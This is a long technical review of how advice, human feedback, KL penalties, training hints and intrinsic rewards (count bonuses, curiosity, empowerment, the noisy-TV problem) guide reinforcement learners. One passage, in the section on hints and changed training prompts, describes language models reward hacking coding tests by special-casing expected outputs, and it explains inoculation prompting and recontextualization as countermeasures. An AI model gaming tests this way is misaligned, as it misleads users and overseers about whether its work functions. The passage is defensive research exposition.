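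Knox and Stone traced the trouble with high starting estimates to the order in which the agent tries actions. Every step gives a reward of -1, so estimates that start at 0 can only fall. An advised agent tries the advised actions first and lowers its estimates for them, which makes the untried actions look better. When good advice weakens, the agent therefore turns to the bad actions it hasn't tried.

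The test of the potential-based version was weak because it set each state's potential to the highest predicted feedback for any action there, which discards the trainer's opinion about which action is better. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback mostly compares actions and carries little information about how good a state is. Their formula also left out the discount factor, so it matches exact potential-based shaping only when γ is 1.

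Guidance can improve the policy a learner ends up with, as well as save time. After 1,000 episodes, the learner without feedback still averaged only −98.8 or −102.8 per episode, depending on its starting estimates. Almost all the methods that were ahead of it after 500 episodes had already passed that level by then. A learner that approximates its values can settle on a mediocre policy, and early guidance can lead it to a better one.

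In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the comparison with the four best methods and added Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task. They also varied the strength of the feedback to see how sensitive each method was to that setting. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing earned more total and final reward than either the learner without feedback or the agent that used only feedback. Adding feedback to the reward helped on Mountain Car but made no significant difference on Cart Pole, even at the best strength they tried. Adding feedback permanently to the estimates gave results in between.

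They concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects the choice of action and the less it interferes with what the agent learns from each step. One reason may be the kind of information people give. A trainer who approves of a move is usually judging where it will lead, so the feedback is closer to the action's value than to a reward for it. Adding this feedback to the reward mixes value into reward, the mistake that Marklund and colleagues analysed, and rewards the agent again at every step for the same expected outcome.

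This evidence comes from two small control tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the feedback model for Cart Pole. It supports keeping feedback out of the reward for learners of this kind, but doesn't show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

A fixed fading schedule also assumes that the trainer has finished before the agent starts learning. To let trainers step in later, Knox and Stone tied the weight to how recently the trainer had trained the agent in similar situations. It rises where the trainer is active, stays low elsewhere, and decays when the trainer stops. Agents in all the guided conditions earned more reward than the agent without feedback, but each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

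### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Action biasing still requires a designer to decide how many points a person's approval is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoid that choice by treating each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, the probability that the action is optimal is

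C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 80%, and three give 98.5%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel and give 50%. When only one action in a state can be best, labels for the other actions count too, and the weight for action a becomes

C^(Δ for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

The agent multiplies these weights by the probabilities from its own experience. Suppose its experience gives left a 30% chance of being the better of two actions, and the trainer has labelled left as correct once. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for left and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for right, so the agent goes left about 63% of the time. If further experience lowers the 30% to 5%, the agent goes left only about 17% of the time with the same label. The advice has less influence as the agent's own estimate becomes more certain, without a schedule for phasing it out.

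Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They replaced the human trainer with a program so that they could control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was right. The table gives total reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs and scaled so that 0 is the total for the learner without feedback and 1 is the best possible total.

| Feedback and game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added to reward |
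|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right: Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| After every action, always right: Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| After half the actions, 80% right: Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| After half the actions, 80% right: Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| After every action, 55% right: Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| After every action, 55% right: Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

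These results qualify the earlier finding. Action biasing beat added reward in every row, and also when feedback was rare but correct, though often only slightly. Control sharing did worse than added reward in every case. It sometimes lets the feedback alone determine the action, so poor feedback does a lot of damage before the schedule makes this less frequent.

The added rewards also caused loops. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to reduce the reward for a "right" label to 1, compared with 100 in Pac-Man, because larger values made the agent loop when feedback was rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost arrived.

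Advise had an advantage in this comparison because it received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned on perfect feedback. The researchers also tested Advise with wrong values of C. With an estimate of 0.55, it made almost no use of feedback that was right 80% of the time. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate can produce a worse final policy, especially when feedback is very rare. The formula also assumes that errors are random. If a trainer always makes the same mistake in the same state, each repetition makes the agent more confident in the wrong action.

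The schedules of the other methods also suited only one size of task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, the same schedules faded out the guidance long before the agent had learned much. The three other methods had almost no effect there, while Advise still improved learning.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels amounts to converting them into values. This is partly right, since Δ is a score for each action. But the agent uses Δ only to compare actions within one state and never adds it up along a route, so it can't collect approval by going in circles.

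Human trainers can also get frustrated, which tests with simulated feedback can't detect. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) lets people tell the agent in words what to do, and was designed partly to improve their experience. The method was tested both in simulation and with human participants, and could outperform policy shaping.

### The attempt to turn any advice into a potential

Advice about actions would be easier to use safely if a designer could convert it automatically into a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015, called dynamic potential-based advice. Let A(s, a) be the number an adviser assigns to an action, for example 1 for a recommended action and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a potential alongside its usual estimates, with the update

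Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

where η is a learning rate. It adds γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to its reward, using the latest value of each potential.

The method works because of the minus sign in front of A. Once Φ has settled, the bracket is zero on average, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The agent therefore receives the adviser's number as reward, written as a difference of potentials.

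As with any potential over actions, the agent has to add a correction when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the right correction was the starting value of the potential, Φ, so if Φ started at zero, the agent could skip the correction and still learn the best policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, by Behboudian and colleagues, shows that this argument fails because the starting value of Φ is the right correction only for the first step of training. At any later time t, the shaped value of an action is its true value minus Φ at time t, so the agent has to add the current value of Φ back. An agent that adds nothing is learning from the advice as reward, and potential-based shaping doesn't protect against that.

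A test in a grid of four squares confirmed this. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best route, and more exploration at the start didn't help. With the corrected formula, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice.

When the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential keeps falling in early training, so its value when the agent chooses an action is lower than the value that was added to the reward earlier. If Φ for a recommended action was −0.2 then and is −0.5 now, the agent's estimate for that action is 0.2 too high, and adding −0.5 makes it 0.3 too low. Good advice therefore biases the agent against the recommended action until the potential stops changing.

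Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps two separate sets of estimates. Q learns only from the task reward, and Φ learns only from the advice, with the same kind of update as before. The agent combines them when it acts, by picking the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Because Φ is trained on the negative of the advice, −Φ is the total discounted advice the agent can expect after an action. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/N after each episode, so it reaches 0 after N episodes. The agent is then an ordinary learner with unaltered estimates. PIES is similar to action biasing, but it also accounts for the advice the agent will receive later, while TAMER's model predicts only the immediate response.

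In the four-square grid, PIES found the best route even with bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. It also improved learning with good advice in two larger tasks, a 20-by-20 grid and Cart Pole. The adviser recommended moving right or down in the larger grid, and pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning in Cart Pole.

Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice only on the tiny grid, where mistakes do little harm. They also chose N after trying several values, and the best was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance, because a long fade wastes training if the advice is bad and a short one loses most of the benefit if it is good.

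The guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action after the advice has gone, often enough to correct its estimates. If the designer reduces exploration on the same schedule as the advice, the agent may finish training knowing little about the places the adviser told it to avoid.

### Starting estimates and demonstrations

Advice can also be applied just once, early in training. Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, had GPT-4o list pairs of situations and actions and estimate a value for each, positive for helpful actions and zero or negative for unhelpful ones. For a robot arm facing a drawer, moving backwards would receive a low value. After 5,000 steps of exploration, Wu trained the agent's value network to match these estimates and moved its policy towards the helpful actions and away from the unhelpful ones. The agent then continued learning from the task reward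 as usual.

Across 20 tasks, the method improved sample efficiency by an average of 16.87% over the best alternative in each task. It isn't clear how much of this came from the language model's advice. Wu's procedure starts 20 agents, removes the ten worst after some further exploration, and averages the rest. This selection alone could raise the average.

A language model's mistake in the starting values can last if a low value keeps the agent away from a useful region, even though no term in the reward supports the mistake. Wu argues that wrong starting values can't affect the final result because learning corrects them, but the theorem concerns the best policy for the data the agent has collected, and that data would not cover the region the agent avoided.

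A demonstration adds data that the agent would be unlikely to find on its own. If a Q-learning agent in the two-button task replays one recorded success 20 times, each replay carries the value of success back by one press, and the agent ends with a positive estimate for every correct press. Knox and Stone describe a system by Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues in which a virtual robot learned from demonstrations as ordinary experience with rewards attached. When demonstrations are used this way, a clumsy one wastes time but doesn't add any reward for clumsy actions.

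Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that developers usually train a language model to imitate demonstrations (example answers) before reinforcement learning begins. This stage raises the probability of each example answer given its prompt, whether or not the answer would earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning can correct a bad habit afterwards, but only if the model sometimes produces a better answer for comparison.

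### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers often keep a language model close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty during reinforcement learning. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference policy, the model trains on

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer costs more the further the model has raised its probability above the reference.

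This looks like an added reward, but it differs from all the others in depending on the policy itself. A fixed reward makes it best to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Here, each increase in an answer's probability makes the answer less rewarding, so the best policy usually spreads its choices. That policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the average training reward, which becomes

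β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The first term doesn't depend on π, so π* is best.

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the trained policy as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty is guidance because it encodes what the designer believed about good answers before seeing any reward. Griffith and colleagues combine advice with experience by the same kind of multiplication.

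Unlike the guidance in PIES, this guidance fades only if the designer lowers β. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the reference policy is right 20% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy under the penalty is right only 40% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% when β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore changes the final policy even when the reward is perfect.

Designers accept this cost because the reward is often imperfect. Suppose a good answer earns 1 and has a reference probability close to 1, while a faulty reward model gives 2 to a nonsense answer with a reference probability of one in a million. Potential-based shaping would leave nonsense as the best policy. With the penalty, the odds of nonsense are

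10⁻⁶ × exp(1/β)

The best policy gives the nonsense answer about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. The switch comes at about β = 0.07, so a moderate reduction in strength can remove nearly all the protection.

The same penalty holds back good ideas that are unlikely under the reference policy. An original proof and a trick that exploits a flaw in the reward model may both have a reference probability of one in a million, and if they earn the same reward, the formula gives them the same probability. If an answer's reference probability is zero, no reward is large enough to make the model produce it.

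### Hints and changed training prompts

Action biasing needs an estimate of each action's value, which most language-model training lacks. Yang and colleagues find that methods that adjust the policy directly dominate for language models, and that methods based on value estimates remain largely unexplored. Designers can instead guide the model through its prompt.

A hint, such as part of a solution in the prompt, can make success common enough to learn from. With eight answers per group, raising the chance of success from 1% to 30% cuts the share of groups in which every answer fails from 92% to about 6%.

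The model then learns to solve problems that come with hints, but users won't supply hints. One remedy is to shorten the hints during training, which, like PIES, requires a schedule. If the hints disappear too quickly, the model stops solving the problems.

Another remedy is to let the model write its answer with the hint, then remove the hint from the prompt before updating the model. An exact update would weight each answer by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. If a good answer has a probability of 30% with the hint and 0.01% without, its weight is 1/3,000, so the hint barely helps. Leaving out the weight gives a useful signal, but the model then largely imitates a demonstration, and it may learn to write down a key step it cannot find by itself.

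Two other techniques change the prompt to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Suppose a model is rewarded for passing coding tests and can pass them by special-casing the expected outputs. A designer could add a penalty for each trick they discover. Inoculation prompting instead keeps the reward unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits or even requests the trick. Users later get the model without that instruction. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked, and is less likely to learn to cheat by default.

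Recontextualization uses one prompt to generate answers and another to train on them. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, which should make cheating rarer. The designer then updates the model as though it had written them under a prompt that allowed cheating. If some answers cheat anyway, the update associates the cheating with a prompt that allows it.

Neither technique removes the incentive to cheat, because the faulty reward still reinforces cheating throughout training. Inoculation prompting may even increase cheating during training, since the prompt encourages it.

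Hints work only if the skill the model learns under one prompt carries over to others, whereas inoculation works only if the bad habit does not. A learner that kept a separate table entry for every prompt would carry nothing over, so inoculation would work perfectly and hints would be useless. A language model carries over some of what it learns, and the reward doesn't determine whether that includes the skill or the habit, so the designer has to test the trained model with the prompts that users will write.

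## What intrinsic rewards measure

Advice, demonstrations and hints all come from someone who knows something about the task. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, such as how often it has visited each place, so a designer can use one without knowing where the goal is.

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that kept playing with mechanical puzzles although nobody rewarded them for it. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* credits him with coining the term "intrinsic motivation" for this behaviour. Monkeys that began to receive rewards for playing explored the puzzles less on their own than monkeys that were never rewarded.

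Jürgen Schmidhuber gave learning programs a similar drive in 1991. One version rewarded the agent for events it predicted badly, and another rewarded it for getting better at predicting. In the mid-2000s Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez applied psychologists' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation to reinforcement learning, hoping that curious agents would build reusable skills. In animals, new sights and sounds can activate dopamine cells much as an unexpected reward does, and the response fades with familiarity, according to *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation*.

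Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that every reward signal arises inside the agent, so being internal is not enough to make a reward intrinsic. Even the pleasure of food depends on how hungry the animal is. They see a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, based on how directly a behaviour serves evolutionary success. A survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, "independently of their semantics". For example, a curious agent may be rewarded for seeing a new image, whether or not the image shows a key.

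### Four signals

The simplest signal is a visit count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, it receives

β/√N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. In a video game the exact same screen may never appear twice, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability ρ, and after one more round of training on that screen it gives it a higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

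ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, the pseudo-count is 2 and the bonus is 0.71. A familiar screen barely changes the model, so it has a high pseudo-count and a small bonus. The assumption behind counting is that whatever the agent still needs to find is probably somewhere it has rarely been.

Prediction error rewards surprise. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation x′ from the current observation x and its action a, and receives

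−log₂ p(x′ | x, a)

An event earns a reward of 3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8, and no reward if the model gave it a probability of 1. In practice, many systems use the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of the next image. Using this signal assumes that surprise comes from a lack of knowledge that experience can correct.

Information gain rewards a change in beliefs. The agent has a list of possible worlds, w, with a probability q(w) for each before an observation and p(w) after it. The reward is

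Σ p(w) log₂(p(w)/q(w))

If an observation changes the probabilities of two equally likely worlds to 80% and 20%, the information gain is 0.28 bits. If it settles which world is real, the gain is 1 bit. Pure randomness earns no reward, because a coin toss that is equally fair in every possible world leaves the probabilities unchanged. This measure relies on a stronger assumption, that the agent has a suitable list of worlds and can update its beliefs correctly. It also gives every bit equal value.

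Empowerment measures how much the agent can influence what it will observe. If A is a sequence of actions and O is the observation that follows, empowerment is

max I(A; O)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that O reveals about A, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. In the middle of the corridor, left and right lead to different squares, so one step gives 1 bit. A jammed robot that can't move has an empowerment of 0. The assumption is that control over one's surroundings is useful whatever the goal turns out to be.

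None of the four formulas includes a goal. A designer can use the same count bonus in a maze, a video game or a robot, whereas a bonus for overtaking is useful only in racing. The count bonus encodes knowledge about how environments tend to work, so it can serve as a learning bias for many tasks.

An intrinsic reward is still an added reward, so it works purely as a learning bias only if it fades once the agent has learned what it needs. A count bonus always fades in a world with finitely many states, but prediction error fades only where the world is predictable. Empowerment need not fade, since a robot in the middle of the corridor earns 1 bit at every step, however well it knows the corridor.

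### Optimism and count bonuses

Count bonuses have the best theoretical support. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, A and B, with unknown average payouts. It has pulled A 100 times, averaging 0.6, and B four times, averaging 0.4. With a bonus of 1/√N for a lever pulled N times, A scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent tries B. If B's average stays at 0.4, its score drops below 0.7 after eight more pulls, and the agent goes back to A.

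This is optimism under uncertainty. The agent treats each option as being as good as the evidence allows. If the optimism is justified, the agent earns a high reward; otherwise it gathers data that reduce the bonus.

A short argument limits the cost of the mistakes. Suppose the bonus c/√N is large enough that each lever's observed average is always within c/√N of its true average. The best lever's score is then never below its true average. A lever that is worse by Δ can win only if its observed average plus its bonus reaches that level, and its observed average is at most c/√N above its true average. So the agent pulls it only while

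Δ ≤ 2c/√N, or N ≤ 4c²/Δ²

With c = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the agent makes this mistake about 100 times at most.

In a task with many steps, the bonus for an untried action also raises the value of the states that lead to it, so the agent plans a route to it. In the two-button task, an agent that always heads for the next untried button fails at most 20 times, the same limit as with a perfect potential. Strehl and Littman proved in 2008 that if a learner gets a bonus of β/√N for each action in each state, the number of poor choices it makes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. UCBVI, which Gupta and colleagues combined with a guess at the value function, also uses a count-based bonus.

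These proofs require the agent to keep a separate count for every action in every state. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, 2015) says that this often makes such methods impractical in large problems, despite their strong guarantees. Pseudo-counts make count-based methods usable in large problems, but the proofs no longer apply.

The weight of the bonus also loses its justification. In the proof, the weight follows from how wrong an estimate could be, but in training it can come from trial and error, even when the bonus formula has a good theoretical basis. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tried eight weights between 0.5 and 0.0001 for a pseudo-count bonus on Atari games and kept the one with the best final score on a single game.

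### Curiosity in video games

That single game was *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard test of exploration. To get the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent that explored by taking occasional random actions, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

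In 2016, an intrinsic reward based on pseudo-counts brought quick progress on several hard Atari games, above all *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced RND, which trains one network to copy the output of another whose random weights never change. The copy is poor on unfamiliar screens and improves as they become familiar, so its error measures novelty. An agent trained with this error as its only reward consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

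In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They hid the end of each game from the agent because that signal can reveal the goal. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward for every step survived is enough to produce a high score.

The curious agents with the best-performing features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. A version with more parallel training discovered 11 levels in *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents played both sides in *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the emulator reached its limit and began cycling through background colours.

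In some games, the curious agents scored below even random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because game designers lead players through a series of new challenges. Dying also returns the agent to a familiar start, so a curious agent tends to avoid it. A robot that falls off a table, by contrast, might see something new as it falls, so curiosity could reward the fall.

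More direct evidence that a curiosity reward is useful came from a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the agent started as far as possible from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the same maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

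The television violates the assumption that surprise fades with experience. If it has eight equally likely channels, each press earns 3 bits of surprise, because even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8. Suppose the designer gives curiosity a weight of 0.01 and γ is 0.99. Pressing the button forever is worth 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3, while reaching a goal with a reward of 1 is worth at most 1. The curiosity reward has therefore changed the best policy, as the flat bonus did in the corridor.

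*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the agent doesn't know, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. A prediction error doesn't show which kind caused it.

A grid-world experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows that rewarding raw prediction error can almost completely stop learning. In half of a 30-by-30 grid, each square showed a fixed pattern, while each square in the other half showed 200 random bits that changed on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent that pursued raw prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed squares. Even the best possible prediction of the random bits has an error of about 7.07, so the model had learned almost nothing about the fixed patterns. The agent started just inside the random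 half, which made it easy to get stuck there.

Changing what the agent predicts removes some of these distractions. One popular method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts only features that help to identify which action the agent took. The agent can then ignore a television that is already on, because its actions don't affect the picture. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails when the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect the picture. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that using prediction error as a sign of novelty assumes the error will fall with repetition, but the error from the television never falls.

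Schmidhuber's second version avoids the trap in principle by rewarding improvement in prediction. The agent's predictions of a random channel soon stop improving, so the reward stops. A reward based on counts of individual channels would also fade with eight channels, but not with a television that shows endless new pictures.

Rewarding an agent for learning can lead it away from the task, even if the reward measures learning perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity. Describing an environment completely usually takes an enormous number of bits, and a purely curious agent may spend its whole lifetime collecting irrelevant ones. For example, an agent looking for a book in a library would gain information by counting the leaves on the plants, but this wouldn't help it find the book.

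### One hard game and the other 59

Much of the evidence for intrinsic rewards in large problems came from *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other games. Earlier studies had paired different bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so the team tested every bonus with the same strong Q-learning agent, Rainbow, trained for 200 million frames. Their baseline received no bonus and took a random action 1% of the time after an initial period. They also tested NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights and also uses no bonus.

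The table gives average scores over five runs for *Montezuma's Revenge* and four of the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards.

| Game | Random actions | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
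| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

RND scored nearly seven times as much as random actions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but random actions beat every bonus in *Gravitar*. *Venture* was one of the games where pseudo-counts succeeded in 2016, but their advantage disappeared with Rainbow as the learner. In *Freeway* and *Pitfall!*, the two games not shown, the methods differed little.

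Over all 60 Atari games, RND scored higher than random actions in 25 and lower in 34, with one tie. Many of these differences are small. NoisyNets scored higher than random actions in 44.

The bonuses might have done badly on other games because the researchers had tuned them on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and pseudo-counts on five easier games. Scores rose on some of those five, but neither method gained a general advantage on other games. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Perhaps the bonus faded before the agent found anything useful. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) lists such vanishing rewards as a weakness of both novelty and prediction-error methods. Fading keeps a bonus from changing the final goal, but it can also end exploration too soon.

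Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of the bonus's benefit. Rainbow stores past moves and replays the surprising ones more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus for returning to it. This would help explain why Burda and colleagues, using the PPO algorithm, which lacks this kind of replay, found in a preliminary test that curiosity improved scores in four of five sparse-reward Atari games.

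The comparison tests the bonus alone, though its inventors sometimes combined it with other techniques. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), notes that it left out other techniques from the RND paper that were critical to RND's final performance. The results are good evidence against expecting a bonus to help by default. Bonuses may still help where rewards are very sparse, since the gain on *Montezuma's Revenge* was large and remained after the new tuning.

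### The alarm that may never ring

A learner can score badly because its reward is poor or because it fails to maximise that reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separate these causes by asking what an ideal maximiser of each reward would do.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes one permanent choice, to inspect the machine or to play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it learns nothing at startup, but the display turns on and shows a digit that depends on the button it presses, in a random colour. The agent already knows this rule. In both modes, every second observation after startup shows whether the alarm is ringing.

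The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. The table compares inspecting with playing.

| Expected reward | Inspecting | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus over 1,000 steps | At most 65.2 | At least 85.4 |
| Surprise at startup | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Surprise at each later display step | 0 | 1 bit |
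| Surprise at the first alarm step | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Empowerment per step, long-run average | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Information gained at startup | 1 bit | 0 |

The count bonus rewards observations the agent has seldom seen. The four possible observations are numbered 0 to 3. After inspection, the agent sees almost only 0s, and the bonus for a 0 soon becomes small. An agent that plays keeps seeing other numbers too, so it spreads its visits across more observations and collects a larger bonus. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus plays if the reward is totalled over 64 steps or more. But over an infinite run, every policy's total is infinite and its average per step is zero, so the reward doesn't favour either choice.

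Surprise fails because it rewards a random number in the same way as an answer. At startup, inspecting and playing each produce one of four equally likely observations, so each earns 2 bits of surprise, although only inspecting reveals anything about the alarm. From then on, the random colour gives the playing agent 1 bit at every display step. The alarm is also more surprising to the playing agent, which knows less about it. Playing maximizes discounted surprise at every discount factor below 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't help.

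Empowerment favours playing because the buttons control the digit on the display. The agent cannot affect the alarm, so knowing about it adds nothing to this reward.

To argue that these agents explore badly, Viteri and colleagues compare policies by their records of actions and observations. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if some fixed rule can turn A's record into a convincing imitation of the record B would have produced. The rule may use randomness, but it must work in every possible world without information about which one is real. It may also use a longer record from A to make the imitation more accurate. A strictly dominates B if such a rule exists but no rule can do the same in the other direction, from B's record to A's.

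An inspecting agent can imitate a playing one. It copies its own alarm observations and makes up the display from the known rule. A playing agent can't imitate an inspecting one, because it would have to supply the startup answer. After any finite silence, the alarm might still ring later or might never ring, and the agent's record looks the same in both cases. If s is the probability that a policy inspects, its error in the worst world is

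(1 − s)/2

A policy that always plays therefore has an error of 1/2, no better than a coin toss, however long it watches.

This standard is demanding because it is based on the worst world. After ten silent alarm steps, a playing agent that started with these probabilities gives a future alarm a chance of only 1 in 1,025. Someone who cares about average accuracy would say that the playing agent knows almost as much as the inspecting agent. The standard suits a designer who doesn't trust the starting probabilities, or for whom a late alarm would be a disaster.

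The same gap between average and worst case explains when information gain works. With any discounting, or over any fixed number of steps, it favours inspection. But the undiscounted total over an infinite run is 2 bits for every policy, because the average uncertainty of an agent that keeps watching also shrinks to zero. An agent that maximises that total may therefore either inspect or watch.

The tie can't happen if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that under these conditions, without discounting, a policy that strictly dominates another also earns a higher total information gain. If the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε can't exceed ε/a in any world, so if the average error shrinks to zero, the error in every world does too. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds, with arbitrarily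 small probabilities. The result also extends to some infinite sets of worlds under further conditions. With discounting, it can fail even in a finite set, because at γ = 0.99, one bit now is worth more than two bits 100 steps later.

Other measures of changing beliefs don't share this property. In a second example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time. Information gain gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 and 3, so the agent chooses to learn less. Information gain avoids this because its expected total equals the drop in uncertainty, however many steps the agent takes.

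These results concern policies that maximise a reward exactly, and an agent in training may behave differently. It usually tries both startup choices many times before it settles on one, so its training data may contain the startup answers even if its final policy is to play. The example also doesn't contradict the proofs for count bonuses, which cover bonuses based on counts of each action in each state and added to a task reward. The bonus in this example is based only on counts of what appears on the screen, and it is the agent's whole goal.

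### Sampling answers and being curious

Researchers now use the word "curiosity" for language models too, often for methods that make a model's answers more varied. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, object to this use. They argue that a language model in use is a fixed function from the text so far to probabilities for the next token. Raising the sampling temperature, searching over many answers or retrieving more documents changes the function's output or input, but not the language model's internal model of the world.

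They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the text it can currently read.

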